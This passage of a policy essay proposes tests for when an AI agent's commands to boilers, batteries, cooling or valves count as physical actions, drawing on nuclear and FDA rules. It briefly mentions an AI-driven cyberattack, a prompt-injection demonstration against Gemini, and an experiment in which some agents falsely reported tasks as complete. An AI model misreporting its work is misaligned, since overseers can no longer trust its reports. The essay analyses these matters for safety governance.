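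The events that do become public are also a biased sample. Kolhe opens with three: a cyberattack carried out largely by an AI agent, the calendar attack on Gemini, and the theft of credentials that stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories for five weeks. The first involved intruders, the second was a demonstration by researchers, and the third didn't involve an AI agent, at least in Kolhe's account. In none of them did an owner's agent cause damage while doing its ordinary job. After an intrusion, investigators recover files and publish reports, as happened in Monterrey, but a heating engineer who finds a bad setpoint changes it back without publishing a report.

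Electricity is a partial exception. Grid operators measured both losses of data-centre load in Virginia to the second and published the results. If a tenant's scheduler had paused the jobs instead, the same instruments would have recorded the drop in load but not the reason for it. The agent's own account might not reliably explain it either. Van der Laan cites an experiment, *Agents of Chaos*, in which some agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it wasn't. A useful record would have to combine the agent's log with readings from the equipment.

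Copying the crash-reporting order would also mean deciding what counts as a crash. On the road, a crash is usually obvious and soon follows its cause, so a 30-second window is reasonable. The drained stripper tripped seven hours after the agent's last action, so under a similar window the trip would not have counted as involving the agent. Near misses would be more informative for slow processes like this, but NHTSA declined to collect them for vehicles because of the extra work. It estimates that complying with its current order already takes 19,208 hours a year, roughly ten full-time jobs across the companies concerned.

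NHTSA also knows which companies make and operate automated vehicles, so it can send its order to them. No authority has a list of the buildings, laboratories and factories whose owners have given an agent a password.

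## When an agent's action should count as physical: proposed criteria

No general rule determines whether the commands an agent sends to equipment such as a boiler count as physical actions. NERC's 15-minute test, Montana's statute and the EU's definition of a safety component each cover some equipment in some places. Other approaches from AI research, nuclear power and medicine supply most of what a general rule would need, but none could serve as one without changes.

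### Grading agents by what they can affect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality of skills. Efficacy matters most for physical control, and depends on both how much an agent can change and what kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it affects material things without a person in between.

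| How much the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it only observes) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| A little | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| A substantial amount | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Nearly everything | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

This grading depends on what an agent can affect, whether or not it has a body. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give both controllers of critical infrastructure and humanoid robots as examples of the top grade. They also note that the same model can have very different grades depending on the tools it is given. A software agent in full control of a dam would be an E.5 on this scale, although Perlo and colleagues, who cite the paper, don't count such agents as embodied AI.

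The grades are too coarse to show whether an agent can move anything physical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3 because it works mainly through people but can also act more directly through API calls. An agent with complete control of a simulation also gets E.3, as does one with a little control over real equipment.

The definition of "mediated" is also too broad, because it requires only that a person perform the action. An environment would count as mediated if a manager approved every command without reading it, or if a stranger turned a valve on an agent's orders. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grades only as initial guidance, and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve them.

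### Who decides, and what depends on the decision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, set out five notional levels in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the plant doesn't use AI |
| 1 | Helps people decide, in uses that wouldn't affect the plant's safety, security or control |
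| 2 | Makes recommendations that could affect them, which a person vets and carries out |
| 3 | Decides and operates under a person's supervision |
| 4 | Decides and operates without a person |

(The NRC published another AI plan in September 2025. Since an executive order a year later, it has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, as NRC's *Super Intelligence* page explains.)

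The levels are useful because they combine who decides with what the decision could affect. The NRC also separates automation from autonomy. A system that shuts a reactor down when a reading passes a fixed limit is automated, because engineers wrote the rule in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. By this distinction, a room thermostat is automatic and an agent that chooses its setpoint is autonomous, so connecting the agent makes the overall system autonomous even if the thermostat itself is unchanged.

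However, the levels leave out agents that act alone on something unimportant, such as the heating in a reactor's visitor centre. Level 1 covers only help for human decisions, and levels 3 and 4 cover only operations that could affect the plant's safety, security or control. This omission matters little at a nuclear plant, but many agents in ordinary buildings do this kind of work.

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC) later treated the consequences of failure as a separate scale in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). If a failure could seriously affect safety, they also consider whether there is time for someone to verify the AI's output before it takes effect. If there isn't, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage.

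The paper gives an example of how even an AI system that only gives advice can affect safety. The system analyses maintenance data for a turbine and identifies work that the plant could skip. The turbine then trips more often, each trip shuts down the reactor, and the protection systems have to act more often than their designers intended. The regulators don't try to quantify such risks.

According to the NRC, an October 2024 review of its regulations and more than 500 guides found them generally sufficient for AI, with some points to clarify. This is plausible for an agency that licenses each plant and already knows what is in it, but office heating has no licensing agency.

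### Software that drives a medical device

US medical law comes closest to regulating commands by their physical effects. Under its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the Food and Drug Administration oversees software that connects to a medical device to control it, if a malfunction could endanger a patient. This includes wireless connections and applies to any kind of computer. Examples include software that inflates a blood-pressure cuff and a phone app that controls an insulin pump.

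Software that is an accessory to a medical device doesn't automatically share the device's risk class. FDA's *Medical Device Accessories* explains that, since 2017, the law has required the agency to classify an accessory, including software, by the accessory's own risks.

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) applies this approach to software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver them. Several of its requirements would suit an agent that runs a boiler:

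- The software and the pump must share information about their state, such as the reservoir level and any errors.
- The software must stay safe when it receives data outside the expected range or loses its connection.
- It must record each command and the pump's confirmation.
- It may normally command only pumps that the agency has cleared for outside control.

In February 2026 the FDA cleared a Medtronic algorithm under this rule. Its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) describes the algorithm as "a software-only device with no user interface". So a program with no hardware of its own can be a medical device because of its effect on a pump.

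The weakness is that the law depends on intended use. In the agency's example, an app that switches on a small lamp is a medical device if its maker promotes it for examining patients, but not if the maker sells it as a general light. Companies that provide general-purpose information technology don't count as device makers, so the supplier of a general-purpose agent could argue that the rule doesn't apply to it, even if a customer connects the agent to a pump. The insulin rule also requires clinical data, which makes sense for a pump attached to a patient but not for an office boiler.

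### Four tests

The tests below are this reference's own proposal. No law or standard contains them in this form. An agent's action would count as physical if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. **Path:** does the command change the state of an actuator, or of a load with a comparable effect, with no further independent decision on the way?
2. **Hazard:** could the worst command that the interface accepts, across everything the agent controls, injure people, damage property or interrupt an essential service?

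Two more questions would decide how strict the owner's duties should be:

3. **Limit:** is there an independent limit that prevents this harm?
4. **Time:** is the harm irreversible, or does the time to detect the problem plus the time to respond reach or exceed the time to harm?

Strict duties would apply to a physical action that has no independent limit if the harm is irreversible or if

*t*(detect) + *t*(respond) ≥ *t*(harm).

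A person makes an independent decision only if they can see the relevant state of the equipment, have time to judge the command and are free to refuse it. A controller that follows a new setpoint doesn't make an independent decision, so changing a setpoint meets the path test. Automatic checks count as possible limits but don't break the path, because otherwise an owner could escape every duty by adding a range check that allows nearly every command. For the same reason, an agent that recommends and a second agent that executes count as one.

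The words "a load with a comparable effect" extend the path test to software that schedules computing jobs, because pausing jobs that draw 20 MW affects the grid much as disconnecting a 20 MW factory would. Every program changes a processor's power use a little, so without the hazard test, this part of the path test would cover far too many actions.

The hazard test uses the worst command because a lost minus sign, a planted instruction or a manager's bad order can each produce it. If the interface accepts only 18 to 24 °C and the agent can't alter that range, the worst command is 18 or 24 °C. The test covers all of an agent's equipment together because 100,000 thermostats that are harmless individually can disturb a grid. The harm must be realistic, not merely imaginable, and materials the owner gave the agent to use up, such as reagents, don't count as damaged property.

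Protections beyond the interface, such as interlocks, affect how strict the duties are but not whether the action is physical. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a good backup can take an agent out of the high-risk rules. Under this proposal, the action stays physical, and the owner has lighter duties only while the protection works and only if it prevents the harm in question. For example, a cut-out that stops a boiler from overheating does not keep pipes from freezing.

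Irreversible harm means death, permanent injury or the loss of something irreplaceable. It calls for strict duties even when there seems to be plenty of time to intervene, because the timing calculation assumes that the alarm will work and someone will respond. If that assumption occasionally fails, an owner can accept a ruined server but not a resident's death.

For any physical action, the owner would have to list what the agent can reach and the worst command for each item, log the agent's commands under its own name, decide what the equipment does when the agent stops responding, and report serious harm. Under the strict duties, the owner would also have to get a safety assessment before connecting the agent, have a competent person approve any command that could cause serious harm, and report near misses. An owner who finds this too expensive could install an independent limit instead,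 which would usually be better.

### A server hall that loses its cooling

Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a server hall and stops it by mistake when the air is at 24 °C. The air then warms by 1 °C a minute, and damage to the servers starts at 35 °C. The time to harm is

(35 − 24) / 1 = 11 minutes.

An alarm rings when the air reaches 27 °C, which takes 3 minutes. A technician then needs 10 minutes to reach the hall and restart the cooling. Detection and response therefore take 13 minutes, by which time the air is at 37 °C. The agent's command went straight to the equipment and could damage property, so the action is physical. The harm is reversible because the owner can replace servers. However, 13 minutes is more than 11, so strict duties apply.

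Starting with a colder hall doesn't help, because it delays the alarm and the damage equally. To prevent damage, the technician must respond in less time than the air takes to warm from the alarm temperature to the point of damage, which is 8 minutes here. Lowering the alarm to 25 °C helps a little, but detection and response still take 1 + 10 = 11 minutes, which is no less than the time to harm.

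The agent's other powers can make the result worse. If it also schedules the servers' work, it could raise their load while the cooling is off. If the temperature then rose by 2 °C a minute, the technician would have only 4 minutes after the alarm. If the agent controls five halls, it could stop the cooling in all of them, and one technician couldn't attend to all five at once. An alarm that the agent can silence shouldn't count towards detection.

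Now suppose the owner installs a separate thermostat with its own sensor, which starts a backup cooler at 30 °C. The air reaches that temperature after 6 minutes. If the backup takes 2 minutes to have an effect, the air peaks at about 32 °C. The agent can't change the thermostat or the backup, so they are an independent limit and the duties become less strict. If the thermostat only sent a request to the controller that the agent commands, the agent could overrule it, and the strict duties would apply again.

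A real hall warms unevenly, and some servers may overheat before the sensor reads 35 °C, so an owner should use the fastest plausible warming rate rather than the average. Even a rough estimate is more useful here than a fixed deadline such as NERC's 15 minutes. If a pipe takes ten hours to freeze in a building that is empty all weekend, nobody will be there to act in time.

### One agent from each sector

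| Agent | Path | Hazard | Independent limit | Irreversible or too fast? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating agent in an office | Yes | Yes, in a hard frost | Only if there is a frost thermostat | Too fast if nobody is there | Physical; strict without the thermostat |
| Dispatcher of 100,000 home batteries | Yes | Yes on a small grid; mainly local equipment on a large one | On each battery, but usually not on the fleet | Too fast | Physical; strict on a small grid |
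| GPT-5 at Ginkgo's laboratory | Yes | No, with the reagents and volumes it had | Not needed | Not relevant | Not physical |
| Speech-controlled spray-coating machine | Yes | Yes, if the robot arm can hit someone | Only if a guard stops the arm by itself | Irreversible if the injury is permanent | Physical; strict without the guard |

Limiting the office agent's access can change whether its actions count as physical. With the free BACnet package, the agent can write to every device it can reach, so its worst command may affect something more dangerous than a thermostat. If the owner instead lets it change only one temperature setpoint, with a fixed minimum of 12 °C, its actions in most offices would no longer count as physical. The same agent in a care home would still need attention, because 12 °C can kill a frail resident.

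For the batteries, the result depends on the grid. Switching all of them from discharging to charging changes the balance between supply and demand by 1,000 MW. That would lower the frequency by about 0.024 Hz, based on the frequency response measured in July's Virginia event. The drop would be harmless, though the switch could overload local transformers. On a grid with a hundredth of that response, the frequency would fall by an estimated 2.4 Hz. Relays there would cut off customers to prevent a total collapse, but they can't count as the independent limit because cutting off customers is itself the harm. A cap in the inverters on how fast the batteries switch between discharging and charging could count if the agent can't alter it and the grid's reserves can keep up.

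GPT-5 meets the path test because Ginkgo's staff loaded the machines without judging each mixture. Its worst design could waste a plate, which is a consumable. But the staff added reagents during the project, and each addition changes the worst possible design, so the laboratory would have to repeat the hazard test each time.

### An approver who cannot see the machine

Suppose a manager at home receives the prompt "write 15 to analogValue,1" and clicks "approve". The manager can't see the machine's state, so Taukoor and colleagues' proof about filters that see only the command applies equally to the manager. The click isn't an independent decision, and the agent still controls the valve directly.

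US medical law already makes a similar distinction for advice. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that makes recommendations to a doctor is exempt from the device rules only if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and needn't rely mainly on the software. In one example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary medical information, but it does intend to oversee the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. One likely reason is that a doctor with less time is more likely to follow the software without checking it.

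In January 2026, the agency relaxed another part of this guidance. It now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions, including independent review, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains. This approach is sensible for equipment too, since an operator needs to see the water level but doesn't need five pump speeds to choose from.

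### An agent that writes a program for later

An agent may write controller code in October that moves nothing until January, but the delay doesn't break the path from the agent's action to its physical effect. An engineer who understands the equipment could break that path by reading the program and deciding whether to load it. Verification software could serve as an independent limit if it checks for the relevant danger and the agent can't bypass it.

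The nuclear regulators' example of this situation is AI that helps design or maintain safety systems. There is time to verify the output, but an unnoticed error could seriously affect safety, so the regulators call for a robust verification process.

The clock for detection, response and harm should start when the program begins to drive the equipment towards harm. Counting the months before the program runs would make the time test far too easy to pass. If the agent left out the lower limit on a heating setpoint, for example, no alarm would ring until the first frost. The worst command is also broader than for an agent that only changes setpoints, because a program can remove the limits on those setpoints.

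### An agent that hires a person to turn a valve

Agents can also act through people who have no connection with the equipment. Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, describes RentAHuman, a start-up through which agents can book people for tasks such as photographing a school building, putting up signs on a campus or reporting on a restaurant's food. Bhatt calls the list of requests an agent can make to people a "Human API". None of the examples involves industrial equipment, but an agent could make the same kind of request about a valve.

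Whether an action meets the path test depends on what the hired person knows. A plumber who understands the system, looks at the gauge and can refuse the job makes an independent decision. A stranger who receives the message "turn the red handle clockwise until it stops and send a photo" does not, and so counts as an actuator under the test. Bhatt draws a similar contrast between a clinician who signs off a treatment plan and one whom an agent only asks to check for a fever.

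Unlike a relay, a worker may smell gas, ask a question or walk away. These responses can prevent harm, but an owner can't rely on them when the worker doesn't know what is normal and needs the money. The action could also injure the worker, so the hazard test has to include a burst of steam from the valve as well as the action's effects elsewhere.

When an agent can hire people, the most harmful command it could give is hard to define, because it makes requests in ordinary language and somebody may agree to almost any task. Physical access is a firmer limit. If a pump station is locked and the agent can't arrange a key, a hired stranger can't reach the valve, so the lock protects the pumps much as an interlock would.

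Bhatt recommends that workers know when an AI agent is directing them and have the right to refuse unsafe tasks, and that agents log whom they asked and what they did with the answer. A worker asked to turn a valve should also be told what it controls and whom to call before turning it. This information could let the worker decide independently whether to turn the valve, which is safer than only adding another log entry.

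If the agent hires someone only to photograph a pressure gauge, the request doesn't meet the path test because nothing moves. If the agent then uses the photograph to set a pump's speed, that command does meet the test, and a blurred or misleading photograph could make the command dangerous.

### Objections to the tests

The path and hazard tests address the objection that these criteria make everything physical. The path test excludes a navigation app, because drivers can see the road and choose another turning. It also excludes a spreadsheet that estimates how much chlorine to buy, if a person checks the figure before placing the order. The hazard test excludes most remaining trivial cases, such as an agent that changes the colour of a lamp.

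The tests would still cover a lot of ordinary equipment, including a home assistant that can switch on a portable heater. A threshold in megawatts or money would reduce the compliance burden, but it would also exclude the care home. It would be better to make the ordinary duties light and let suppliers do most of the paperwork for households.

Nominal approvals are a more serious problem, because an owner has a strong incentive to describe a tired operator as an independent decision-maker. Bhatt argues that developers already use confirmations to shift responsibility to the person who clicks, and that the developer should remain accountable. With physical equipment, the owner who connected the agent often knows more about the danger than the developer does, so the owner should keep at least part of the responsibility.

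The owner should therefore have to show that operators really check commands before approving them. One method is to mix harmful commands in with the genuine ones and have the system discard them even if the operator approves them. If an operator catches all of 20 such commands, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the operator would miss fewer than about 14 per cent of similar ones. If the operator catches all of 60, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. This is a demanding test, and an operator who knows about it may be unusually alert for a while, but it would quickly expose someone who approves everything.

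The tests would also classify the same product differently at different sites, which is a real drawback. A supplier couldn't label a product "not physical", a regulator couldn't look it up in a list of products, and a small owner might classify it wrongly. The result could also change when the owner adds a tool or a new tenant moves in. Montana's list of critical facilities is much easier to apply.

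But the danger differs between sites. The same heating agent can cause discomfort in an office, ruin the stock in a vaccine store and kill someone in a care home, so a single label would be wrong for at least one of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise expect an agent's profile to change with its deployment. A practical compromise could follow the insulin rule, which requires the software's label to identify the connected devices and configurations it can be used with. A supplier of building agents could assess a few common set-ups and publish the most harmful command each tool allows. An owner with one of those set-ups would then only need to check who is in the building, what a failure could damage and how quickly somebody could respond.
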